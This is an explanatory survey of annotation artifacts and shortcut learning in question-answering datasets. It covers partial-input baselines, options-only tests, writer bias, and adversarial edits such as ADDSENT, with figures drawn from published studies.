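# Annotation artifacts and shortcut learning in question-answering datasets

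## What are annotation artifacts and shortcuts?

A question-answering dataset is a collection of questions with known answers, usually together with the passages or tables that contain those answers. Researchers train a language model on one part of the dataset and score it on another. The people and programs that produce the questions leave patterns in them, and some of these patterns let a model predict the answer without the skill the dataset is meant to measure.

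Counting questions in WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia tables, usually begin with "how many". A model trained on them can count correctly when a question begins that way but fail when it asks "what is the quantity of" instead, even though the table and the correct answer are the same. *RobuT* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports this failure and attributes it to the training questions, from which the models had learned to associate "how many" with counting. This finding comes from an initial analysis, and the paper gives no error rate for the change in wording.

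The tie between "how many" and counting is an *annotation artifact*, a regularity that comes from how a dataset was written or collected and that predicts the answer although it is not part of the task. A *shortcut* is a model's decision rule that works on data containing an artifact and fails where the artifact is absent. An artifact is a property of the data, so finding one does not prove that a particular model relies on it. Researchers often test for this with *perturbations*, which are controlled edits to a question, passage or table after which the correct answer is still known. Some perturbations keep the answer the same, such as changing "how many" to "what is the quantity of", while others change it. *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive* (Gardner, Berant and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of turning "Which city would have more trees?" into "Which city would have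 fewer trees?" A model that gives both questions the same answer has missed the change in meaning, a fault researchers call *overstability*.

### Question formats, scores and test sets

In *extractive question answering*, the model answers a question by marking a span of words in a given passage. The best-known dataset of this format is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which contains 107,785 question-answer pairs based on 536 Wikipedia articles. One passage explains that precipitation is condensed water vapor that falls under gravity. The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity".

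Multiple-choice datasets give the model a few options to choose from. RACE (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains 97,687 four-option questions on 27,933 passages, taken from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Teachers wrote the questions to test comprehension. For example, in one passage a girl hands a letter back to the mailman and says that she cannot afford the postage. When a question asks why she handed it back, the option that repeats her excuse is wrong, because she already knew the message from signs on the envelope.

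In *table question answering*, a model answers questions by looking up a value in a table or computing one from several cells. *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (Pasupat and Liang, 2015) introduced WikiTableQuestions, which has 22,033 questions on 2,108 tables. One table lists the Summer Olympics by year, city, country and number of nations. Suppose a model learns to count matching rows whenever a question begins with "how many". "How many events were in Athens, Greece?" is a *shortcut example*, a question that the shortcut answers correctly, because two rows match and the answer is 2. "How many more participants were there in 1900 than in the first year?" is an *anti-shortcut example*. It also begins with "how many", but the answer is 24 minus 14, which counting rows will not produce. The shortcut's accuracy rises with the proportion of shortcut examples in the dataset.

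Two scores are standard for answers in words. *Exact match* is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, and *F1* measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference. If P is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). For example, suppose the reference is "monsoon trough" and the model answers "movement of the monsoon trough". SQuAD's scoring ignores articles, so P is 2/4 and R is 2/2, giving an F1 of 0.67 and an exact match of zero. Differences of this kind explain most of the gap between the two human scores on SQuAD's test set, 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. For multiple-choice questions, accuracy is enough, and guessing on RACE scores about 25%.

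For several years from 2018, the usual way to build a system for such a dataset was *fine-tuning*. The developer takes a model that has already learned from a large body of general text, such as Google's BERT, trains it further on the dataset's own questions and answers, and then scores it on questions held out from training. Rajpurkar's group divided the SQuAD articles at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing. Pasupat and Liang set aside 20% of their tables so that no test table appears in training. Held-out questions produced by the same procedure as the training questions form an *in-distribution test set*. Splitting the data this way stops a model from succeeding by memory alone, but the question writers' habits leave the same artifacts in both the training and test questions.

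*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which gave the general account of shortcuts across machine learning, uses a toy experiment that shows why this kind of test cannot expose a shortcut. The researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. At least three rules could therefore sort the pictures correctly, using shape, the number of white pixels or position. New pictures made in the same way fit all three rules, so a perfect score on them would not show which rule the network had learned. When the researchers moved the objects to other positions, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to use position.

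Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the data they fit. Some rules fit the training data, and some of those also fit held-out data from the same source. This last group includes both shortcuts and the solution the designer intended, and only data that differ systematically from the training data can distinguish them. Most of their examples involve images, such as a classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them, but they name annotation artifacts as a starting point of shortcuts in language processing. For reading comprehension, Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, use the narrower term *reasoning shortcut* for cases where a model can skip a reasoning step that the task should have required.

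### The first annotation artifacts

The term "annotation artifacts" became established through work on *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) must be true, might be true or cannot be true given another (the premise). To build the SNLI dataset, crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI's test items, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied successor, it reached 53.9%, compared with 35.4%.

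The words behind this result reflect how the writers worked. "Nobody" and "no" signal a contradiction because negating the premise is an easy way to contradict it. "Sleeping" does too, because it contradicts almost any activity. Cats appear in contradictions because many of the original photo captions described dogs. Clauses of purpose or cause signal a hypothesis that might be true, since a writer can add an unstated motive to nearly any scene.

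Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into those that the simple classifier had labelled correctly and those it had not. The best of three leading inference models scored 93.4% on the first set of SNLI items and 72.7% on the second. The drop suggests that the artifacts had inflated its overall score of 86.5%, though some items in the second set may also be harder for other reasons. The score on the second set is still about twice the accuracy expected from guessing, so the model had either learned some real inference or found artifacts that the simple classifier missed.

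### How artifacts enter text datasets

Some artifacts come from the examples in the instructions given to crowdworkers. The SNLI guidelines showed workers a premise about two dogs running through a field, with the example hypothesis that there are animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" later became typical words of SNLI's true hypotheses. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) looked for this effect in the instructions of 14 language benchmarks, most of them for question answering. On average, 72.7% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions shared one dominant pattern of a few words, and the same pattern recurred in about 60% of the collected items. For DROP, a dataset about numerical reasoning over passages, seven of the ten instruction examples followed patterns such as "how many yards" or "how many field goals", and so did 62.5% of the questions. For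 two of the datasets, the dominant pattern was much rarer among questions collected without instruction examples than among those collected with them.

A common phrasing is not always an artifact in the full sense, because it need not give away an answer. Parmar's group found that a model trained only on DROP questions with the dominant pattern scored an F1 of 75.7 on other questions with that pattern and 31.8 on those without it. After training on the whole dataset, the model did slightly better on questions without the pattern, 78.9 against 76. So the narrow wording hurt performance when the training data contained nothing else. But in Quoref, a dataset about tracking who or what a passage refers to, a smaller model still scored 13.6 points lower on questions without the pattern after full training.

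People who write questions while looking at a passage tend to reuse its words. To prevent this, SQuAD's designers told workers to use their own words, repeated the reminder above every paragraph and disabled copying and pasting. They also recommended spending four minutes on each paragraph to write up to five questions. Gardner and colleagues judged that the incentives still encouraged close paraphrases in which a question word replaces a noun phrase. Ho and colleagues reproduce an example from a geology passage, which says that finding the key bed may help determine whether a fault is a normal fault or a thrust fault. The question begins "Finding what helps to determine", so a program can find the answer, "the key bed", just by aligning the two sentences.

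Estimates of how common such questions are vary. Lai and colleagues, taking their SQuAD figures from an earlier hand count, report that 39.8% of SQuAD questions simply match words in the passage and another 34.3% paraphrase a single sentence. For RACE, the shares are 15.8% and 19.2%. But Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 SQuAD questions and found some difference from the passage in wording or sentence structure in every one. The first count presumably allowed small differences in questions it classed as matching, but the contrast between SQuAD and RACE is large enough to hold despite this uncertainty.

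Writers also favor the start of a passage. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, found 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training answers (32%) in the first sentence, more than in any other position. The share is similar in the development set (3,637 of 10,570, or 34%), so a model that favors the first sentence benefits equally on the held-out questions. Part of the skew may come from Wikipedia, whose paragraphs often put the main fact first. It is still an artifact, because an answer's position doesn't make it correct. Tables have a similar bias toward certain rows. Short passages can also give away answers. Gardner's group points out that if a question asks "What year" and the passage mentions only one year, the rest of the question is unnecessary.

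Multiple-choice datasets need wrong answers, and people write these differently from right ones. Evidence comes from the story cloze task, in which crowd workers read the first four sentences of a story and wrote one fitting and one unfitting final sentence. The designers had the same person write both so that differences between authors could not help a model, and nine baseline methods scored near chance. But in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) picked the right ending 72.4% of the time with a linear classifier given only the endings. Guessing gives 50%, and the best published system scored only 2.3 points higher than the classifier. The classifier used sentence length and short sequences of words and characters. Wrong endings were slightly shorter on average (8.47 words against 8.75), contained fewer pronouns and used more negative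 words such as "hates". These differences remained even with one author for both endings because the instruction to write a wrong ending had changed the author's style.

Personal style matters when a few people write most of a dataset. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied MultiNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA (science facts, 84 writers) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge, 132 writers). BERT scored 52.2% on OpenBookQA when fine-tuned normally and 56.4% when fine-tuned with a code identifying each question's writer, even though the code contains no information about the subject matter. Gains on the other two datasets were under two points, and the one on CommonsenseQA was not statistically reliable. BERT could also often identify the writer from the text alone. It recognised OpenBookQA's most productive writer, who wrote 24%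 of the questions, with an F1 of 0.8.

Geva and colleagues also tested the model on questions by writers who were absent from training. For OpenBookQA, they held out five different groups of five occasional writers, and accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for each group than on a random split of the same size. The individual figures are rough because each group had written only about 45 to 130 questions, but the drop across all five is harder to dismiss. On the other two datasets, accuracy dropped in only about half of the comparisons.

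Writers may keep producing similar questions because it saves effort. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) asked 73 crowd workers to write difficult multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They collected 1,225 questions and logged working time and keystrokes. They looked for traces of mental rules of thumb: little time or typing, the correct answer entered as the first option, an answer from the first or last sentence of the passage, text copied from the passage, and phrasing repeated from one question to the next. They combined these traces into one score per writer and trained a model on questions from the third of writers with the highest scores. Its accuracy on the remaining questions was 83.40%, compared with an average of 86.94% for models trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen writers.

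The difference of 3.5 points is modest and is based on about 385 training questions. Repeated phrasing by itself made no difference. Researchers also cannot tell from the logs what a writer was thinking, since a person may think for a long time and type little. However, Malaviya and colleagues found moderate correlations between most of the traces and the writers' results on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. These correlations give the interpretation some support.

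Building a dataset automatically avoids the habits of question writers but introduces problems that nobody has looked for. DeepMind used software to make the more than 1.2 million training questions in the CNN/Daily Mail dataset from the bullet-point summaries of news articles. Each question is a bullet point with one name blanked out, and the answer is the missing name. The software also replaced every name in the article with a numbered marker, so that knowledge of the news would not help. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, examined a sample by hand and built two fairly simple systems. One ranked the candidate names by a handful of features, such as how often a name occurs in the article and whether the words next to it match the words next to the blank. It reached 67.9% on the CNN part, more than any single neural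 network had managed until then. The most useful feature was the match of neighboring words, followed by how often a name occurs.

Chen and colleagues' small neural network did better still, scoring 73.6% on CNN and 76.6% on Daily Mail, which they believed was near the ceiling. Most of the remaining questions had been damaged when the dataset was prepared, for instance where the software failed to link "the character" to the person's name. This damage is noise and lowers every system's score. The artifact is in the questions that can be answered. By Gardner's reading of the same hand analysis, surface clues such as overlapping words are enough to answer 97% of them.

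### Legitimate cues and plain difficulty

Many patterns that predict an answer are a legitimate part of the task. If the premise mentions a dog and the hypothesis an animal, the word "animal" is good evidence that the hypothesis is true, because dogs are animals. The word becomes an artifact when writers have used it so much more often in true hypotheses that the hypothesis alone is enough to predict the answer. Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts don't make any individual example incorrect; the problem is that the sample is skewed. Deleting the suspicious examples is a poor remedy because it would remove genuine inferences from "dog" to "animal". Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would also leave the word mostly in the other two classes, where it would become a new artifact.

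Statistical tests can show that a word predicts an answer more often than chance would, but whether it should depends on what the task is supposed to be. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution depends on who is judging. People use "how many" as a sign that the answer is a number, and it is a good one, but the table models are flawed because they seem to need the phrase.

A model's failure on hard questions can also look like reliance on a shortcut. A model may do badly on a new writer's questions because it adapted to the earlier writers' habits, or because the new questions are hard. To separate these causes, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of a prolific writer's questions from the test set into training, while keeping the training set the same size. If the questions were inherently hard, a few examples should help little. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA,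 accuracy rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points for each of the five most productive writers, so unfamiliar style had caused much of the poor performance. On MultiNLI, which has 402,517 examples and 380 writers, the same procedure hardly changed the scores, so the writers there seem to differ mostly in how hard their questions are.

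## Can questions be answered without reading the passage?

The classifier that predicted SNLI labels from the hypothesis alone was a *partial-input baseline*, a model that receives only part of each example. The same test works for question answering. If a model can answer a reading-comprehension question without the passage, or pick the right option without the question, something in the remaining text predicts the answer.

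### How the test works

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure in four steps. Researchers choose which part of the input to keep, remove the rest from every training and test example, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and score it on the reduced test set. Without the new training, a model may fail on reduced examples only because they differ from the complete ones it was trained on, and its failure would not show how much the remaining part reveals about the answer.

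Removing the question or the passage can also break the input format. An extractive model, for example, has no text to select an answer from without a passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, therefore replaced text instead of deleting it. For the passage-only test, they gave each passage a random question but kept the original answer. For the question-only test, they randomized the passage. Where the answer had to come from the passage, they built a new passage from random words and scattered the candidate answers among them.

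A model's score without the passage should also be compared with a baseline. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, but always choosing the most common answer does better if the correct answers are unevenly distributed, so it is the stricter baseline. Extractive questions have no simple guessing rate because a passage contains so many possible spans, so the useful comparison is with the same model's score when it gets both the question and the passage.

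### Scores without the passage or the question

Kaushik and Lipton tested five datasets with three neural models of the time: a key-value memory network, a gated attention reader and QANet. Three of the datasets, the Children's Book Test, Who-did-What and CNN, use fill-in-the-blank questions. In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 consecutive sentences from a children's book, and the question is the next sentence with one word missing. The model chooses among ten words of the same kind. In Who-did-What, the question is the first sentence of a news article with a person's name removed, and the passage is another article about the same events. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for SQuAD, where it gives F1.

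| Dataset | Model | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, named entities | Gated attention | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | Gated attention | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | Memory network | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | Memory network | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| Who-did-What | Gated attention | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
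| CNN | Gated attention | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | QANet | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

On the verbs and prepositions of the Children's Book Test, the memory network scored higher without the story than with it. This is not very surprising, because each question is a sentence with a missing word, and the words around a missing preposition often show which one belongs there. Kaushik and Lipton also tested these two categories only with the memory network, the weaker model. On named entities, it scored 35.0% with the full input, less than half the gated attention reader's score.

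They then gave a version of the memory network only the last of the 20 story sentences. Its accuracy barely changed on named entities (22.8%, against 22.6% with the whole story) and rose on prepositions, but it fell from 48.8% to 45.0% on verbs and from 31.6% to 24.8% on common nouns. So their conclusion that the last sentence is enough for comparable accuracy holds only for named entities and prepositions.

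Who-did-What offers about 3.5 names per question, so guessing would score roughly 29%, but the passage-only model reached 52.2%. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the models had memorized facts about particular people. They judged CNN the most carefully designed of the fill-in-the-blank datasets, and it prevents this memorization from helping by replacing names with numbered markers. The passage-only model still scored 38.3% on CNN, far above chance for passages that contain 26 names on average. Even without the question, a model can use how often a name occurs in the article, which Chen, Bolton and Manning had earlier found to be the second most useful feature.

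The fourth dataset, bAbI, consists of 20 tasks that software generates from templates, with a vocabulary of only 150 words. The passage-only memory network scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks and above 80% on four. On one task, a model given only the question scored 91%, compared with 93% for the full input. The paper gives no guessing rate for the individual tasks, and a score of 50% may be close to chance where only a few answers are possible. On task 3, the passage-only model scored 60% while the full model scored 39%. Removing the question cannot add information, so the full model had presumably learned that task badly.

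Of the datasets Kaushik and Lipton tested, SQuAD was the hardest to answer from the question or passage alone. QANet, a leading SQuAD model at the time, fell to an F1 of 4.0 with only the question and 14.8 with only the passage. Kaushik and Lipton called the dataset unusually carefully designed. They urged creators of new datasets and developers of new models to publish question-only and passage-only scores. Without these scores, a developer may credit a gain to better matching of question and passage when the model has only become better at guessing from the passage. They also suspected that such scores were rare because unfavorable ones make a paper harder to publish.

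Stronger models can answer more questions from the same partial input. In *Possible Stories*, Ashida and Sugawara (2022) fine-tuned DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on the RACE reading-exam questions. The model scored 87.9% with the full input and 60.1% without the passage, more than twice the guessing rate. General knowledge may explain some of this, because an option that is true of the passage is often plausible even without it.

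### A few words of the question

*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) kept the passage and removed only the end of the question. One SQuAD question is "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The passage contains one date, November 2014, so the word "When" is enough to find the answer. On SQuAD as a whole, a model called BiDAF had an F1 of 77.2 with complete questions, 44.6 with the first four words, 25.0 with two and 14.9 with one. SQuAD had looked sound when the whole question was removed, but BiDAF got more than half of its full score from the passage and the first four words.

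Questions in QAngaroo are incomplete database entries, such as "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England". The model scored 47.5 with only the first item of the question, which names the relation, and 49.3 with the full question, so it hardly used the person's name.

Sugawara and colleagues also checked whether the answer was in the passage sentence that shared the most words with the question. This was true for 76.3% of SQuAD questions, although the passages have about five sentences on average. BiDAF's F1 was 80.6 on these questions and 66.4 on the others.

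Sugawara's group combined the two checks to divide 12 datasets into easy and hard questions. A question is hard if the model scores zero when it sees only the first two words of the question, and the answer is not in the passage sentence most similar to the question. All other questions are easy. The group then read 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset, 720 in all, without knowing which were which. They marked a question as invalid if it had no answer in the passage, several defensible answers or only one candidate answer. For each valid question, they recorded the skills it required.

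In the table, scores are F1 for the first five datasets, ROUGE-L (another measure of word overlap) for the next two and accuracy for the rest. The last three columns give percentages from the hand-read samples, first for easy questions and then for hard ones. AddSent is a version of SQuAD with misleading sentences added.

| Dataset | Score, all | Score, hard | Share hard (%) | Valid (%) | Word matching is enough (%) | Needs several sentences or clauses (%) |
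|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.2 | 45.2 | 15.7 | 73 / 77 | 59 / 22 | 23 / 17 |
| AddSent | 50.4 | 23.4 | 25.4 | 90 / 83 | 56 / 24 | 26 / 36 |
| NewsQA | 56.4 | 40.9 | 30.0 | 47 / 60 | 43 / 67 | 36 / 17 |
| TriviaQA | 49.3 | 32.5 | 59.8 | 67 / 63 | 45 / 26 | 35 / 37 |
| QAngaroo | 49.3 | 2.6 | 36.9 | 47 / 33 | 36 / 20 | 57 / 80 |
| MS MARCO | 36.4 | 15.4 | 12.5 | 93 / 97 | 89 / 45 | 7 / 14 |
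| NarrativeQA | 43.7 | 39.6 | 28.2 | 93 / 100 | 46 / 43 | 29 / 47 |
| MCTest | 34.3 | 4.3 | 62.4 | 100 / 100 | 57 / 47 | 47 / 73 |
| RACE | 42.7 | 23.5 | 58.8 | 97 / 100 | 17 / 7 | 59 / 77 |
| MCScript | 75.5 | 28.7 | 27.1 | 100 / 100 | 37 / 47 | 0 / 30 |
| ARC Easy | 43.9 | 20.6 | 53.9 | 93 / 70 | 71 / 52 | 7 / 14 |
| ARC Challenge | 30.1 | 15.6 | 66.4 | 50 / 63 | 33 / 16 | 0 / 11 |

The drop on hard questions comes partly from how those questions were selected. The hard set leaves out every question that the model got right from two words, including lucky guesses. On MCTest, whose questions have four options, the model scored 4.3% on the hard set, far below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because it tends to choose the same option whether it sees two words or the whole question. The scores therefore exaggerate how much these models depended on the two easy routes.

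Reading the questions by hand gives better evidence, though 30 questions is a small sample. In 10 of the 12 datasets, word matching was enough for a larger share of the easy questions than of the hard ones. Using knowledge from outside the passage and combining several sentences or clauses each mattered more for the hard questions in 10 datasets. NewsQA showed the opposite pattern on all three measures, which Sugawara and colleagues attribute to chance variation and to the many ambiguous questions they had to exclude. Some hard questions were flawed, such as the 43% of QAngaroo's hard sample that had no answer in the text provided.

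### Two-paragraph questions that need only one

Some datasets spread the necessary facts over several texts, which is meant to force more reading. HotpotQA gives the model ten Wikipedia paragraphs, two that the question writer used and eight distractors. One question names a nature reserve, the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, and asks what people used to call the animal it protects. The reader is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos and from another that the bonobo was formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can go straight to it.

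Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a version of BERT that could not combine paragraphs. It read each paragraph separately with the question, proposed an answer, and estimated how likely the paragraph was to contain one. Its final answer came from the paragraph with the highest estimate. The model had an F1 of 67.1, while the best published systems were just under 70. Given only five words of the question, starting at the question word, it still reached 52.1.

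People could do the same. Min's group gave graduate students 200 "bridge" questions, in which one paragraph leads to the other as in the bonobo example. Students who saw all ten paragraphs had an F1 of 87.4, and those missing one of the two necessary paragraphs had 82.1. The group then examined 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 had distractors too weak to compete with the answer, 26 contained conditions that a reader could ignore, eight asked for a fact stated in a single sentence, and four had faulty answers. HotpotQA's other type of question, which compares two things, was harder to answer without both paragraphs. On the comparison questions that clearly required both, the model did about as well as guessing.

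Min and colleagues tried harder distractors, replacing the original ones with paragraphs that their own model had wrongly selected as the source of the answer. The model's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but it recovered to 60.1 when they made the same change to the training data and retrained the model. Either the new distractors also left single-paragraph clues, or there were too few good distractors to choose from. Min's group found it hard to pick a small set that would force a model to use both paragraphs.

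### Options without the question

In a multiple-choice test, both the passage and the question can be removed, so that the model sees only the options. DeBERTa scored 46.6% on RACE this way. Ashida and Sugawara tried to prevent models from answering from the options alone in their own dataset. They attached several questions to the same four story endings, all of them possible, so that the correct ending changed with the question. Given only the options, DeBERTa scored 29.1%, close to the guessing rate of 25%.

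DeBERTa scored almost as well without the story (86.4%) as with the full input (88.5%). In one example, Cindy plants vegetables in an area with hungry groundhogs, and a question asks for the most positive outcome for her crops. A reader can pick the ending with a good harvest without reading about the groundhogs. One crowd worker told the researchers that it was practically impossible to write questions that needed the story.

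A high options-only score may come from common sense rather than artifacts. For *CODAH*, Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues (2019) had students write sentence-completion questions meant to defeat BERT. Given only the four endings, BERT scored 52.2%. In one wrong ending, a man phones his mother to tell her that he does not have his phone. Rejecting that ending takes common sense, which the dataset is meant to measure.

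In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) applied the test to large language models, which can answer from a written prompt without fine-tuning. They gave four open models between five and 25 worked examples with the questions removed, followed by a new set of options. The benchmarks were ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer. Meta's LLaMA-2 did best on HellaSwag, with 58.5%, about 33 points above that baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so their style may differ, as it did in the story cloze task.

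Balepur and colleagues looked for the source of these scores in three ways:

- To test for memorized answers, they showed the question but made the options identical, left them blank or removed them. A model could then name the correct letter only if it had seen the item before. Scores barely exceeded the baseline in one case and otherwise did not, so exact memorization is an unlikely explanation.
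- To test for giveaway wording in single options, they had the models judge each option separately. On ARC and MMLU this worked less well than seeing all four together, so the models must have been comparing options. On HellaSwag, two models did better with single options.
- To test whether a model can work out the missing question, they had it write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. In a sample of 43 ARC items where LLaMA-2 produced an answerable question and chose the right option, 42% of its questions had the same meaning as the original.

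The last result makes every options-only score harder to interpret, because a model that reconstructs the question and answers it may have used the skill that the benchmark is meant to test. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) built an auditing tool that separates this case from shortcuts. They gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only the options, asked them to choose an answer and guess the question, and took a majority vote. Another model then compared the guessed question with the real one. An item counts as having a shortcut only if the models solve it and the guessed question would not help someone answer the original. The table shows the results for up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks.

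| Benchmark | Content | Solved from options alone (%) | Counted as shortcuts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Social situations | 52 | 23 |
| OpenBookQA | School science | 51 | 21 |
| SAT | School mathematics | 38 | 21 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 88 | 20 |
| AQuA | Algebra | 22 | 20 |
| HellaSwag | Continuing a description | 84 | 14 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level subjects | 27 | 10 |
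| MMLU | Exams in many subjects | 49 | 9 |
| ARC | School science | 55 | 6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 83 | 6 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 14 | 4 |
| QASC | School science | 13 | 4 |

In the 2026 audit, the models solved 83% of TruthfulQA items from the answer options alone, but only 6% counted as shortcuts. Removing the items with shortcuts also left the ranking of ten language models unchanged. These results suggest that raw options-only accuracy greatly overstates the problem.

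The second column also has weaknesses. It can be too high because a lucky answer usually counts as a shortcut, since the model's guess at the question will usually be wrong. AQuA has five options per question, so random guessing would solve about 20%, and its count of 20% may be mostly luck. The column can also be too low. The same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, so the models may have remembered some of the questions they seemed to infer. The counts also vary by model. For HellaSwag, they are 31% with GPT-5 alone, 21% with Claude alone and 12% with Gemini alone. The automatic comparison of questions agreed with human judgment 82% of the time.

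### What partial-input tests miss

SQuAD passed Kaushik and Lipton's test, yet adding a sentence to the passage can easily mislead models trained on the dataset. Both results make sense if the models rely on words shared by the question and the passage. A model needs both texts to find the sentence that shares the most words with the question, so a partial-input baseline, which gets only one of them, cannot detect this artifact.

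Feng and colleagues cite the conclusion about SQuAD as an example of reading too much into a failed baseline. They demonstrated the problem with an altered version of SNLI, in which they added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. When the premise contained the code word A, B in the hypothesis meant that the hypothesis was true, F that it was false, and D that it might be either. They assigned labels to the other pairs of code words so that every code word occurred with all three labels. A model given both sentences can get every answer from the two code words, but one code word alone doesn't help.

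Feng's group also found a natural case in SNLI. A BERT model given only the hypotheses was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, solving 15% of the items the first model had missed. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the extra word was "camera", and the model correctly changed its answer to contradiction. Similar training examples described children smiling at cameras. Feng's group regard such a word as useless to a human reader. Without the rest of the premise, it does not establish whether this boy was smiling, although people do tend to smile for photographs.

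A successful partial-input baseline shows that a model could do well without part of the input, but a model that receives the full input may still use that part. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI and a related dataset. They chose items that a simple model or a partial-input model answered correctly, and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise she sits on the ox in the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. A model that looked only at the hypothesis would still give the old label, which is now wrong.

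RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, was trained on the complete examples and answered about three quarters of the 600 edited items correctly, so it had clearly learned to use the context. But its accuracy on the original SNLI test was 91%, and it reached only 42% on items where the edit changed the hypothesis from possibly true to necessarily true. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning but cannot prove that a model given the full input ignores the missing part.

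Their evidence comes from one model and two inference datasets. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to more tasks and datasets, and to models that learn from examples in a prompt. They found that models given the full input sometimes rely on the partial cues, to a degree that depends on the task and the data.

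## What happens when the passage or question is altered?

To find shortcuts that use the passage and the question together, researchers give the model complete examples and edit them.

### Oversensitivity and overstability

A model is *oversensitive* if its answer changes when the meaning has not, and *overstable* if its answer stays the same when the meaning has changed. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, explain the difference by comparing language with image recognition. An image classifier is oversensitive when faint noise on a photograph changes its label, although people see the same picture. In language, a small edit usually changes the meaning. "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" differ by two words but report different events. A model that uses the second sentence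 to answer a question about Tesla is overstable.

Ho and colleagues sort edits by whether they change the correct answer, but these categories do not match the two faults exactly. For example, adding the sentence about Tadakatsu to a passage about Tesla does not change the correct answer, but it can still expose overstability.

| Edit | Correct answer | Shortcut it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question | Stays the same | Relying on a phrase that was common in training |
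| Adding a sentence that resembles the question | Stays the same | Answering from the sentence that shares the most words with the question |
| Moving the answer to another part of the passage | Stays the same | Preferring answers in one position |
| Negating the question or reversing a word in it | Changes | Matching the main words and ignoring the rest |
| Changing the order or dates of events | Changes | Assuming that the passage and the question list events in the same order |

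### The ADDSENT test

In 2017, the best SQuAD system had an F1 of 84.7, compared with 91.2 for people. Jia and Liang suspected that word matching accounted for much of this, and they wrote a program called ADDSENT that adds one misleading sentence to the end of a passage. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it works as follows:

1. The program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
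2. It chooses a false answer of the same type as the true one from a list with one prepared answer for each of 26 types. Here the type is a proper noun that the software cannot classify further, and the prepared answer is "Central Park".
3. It uses about 50 handwritten grammar rules to turn the altered question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
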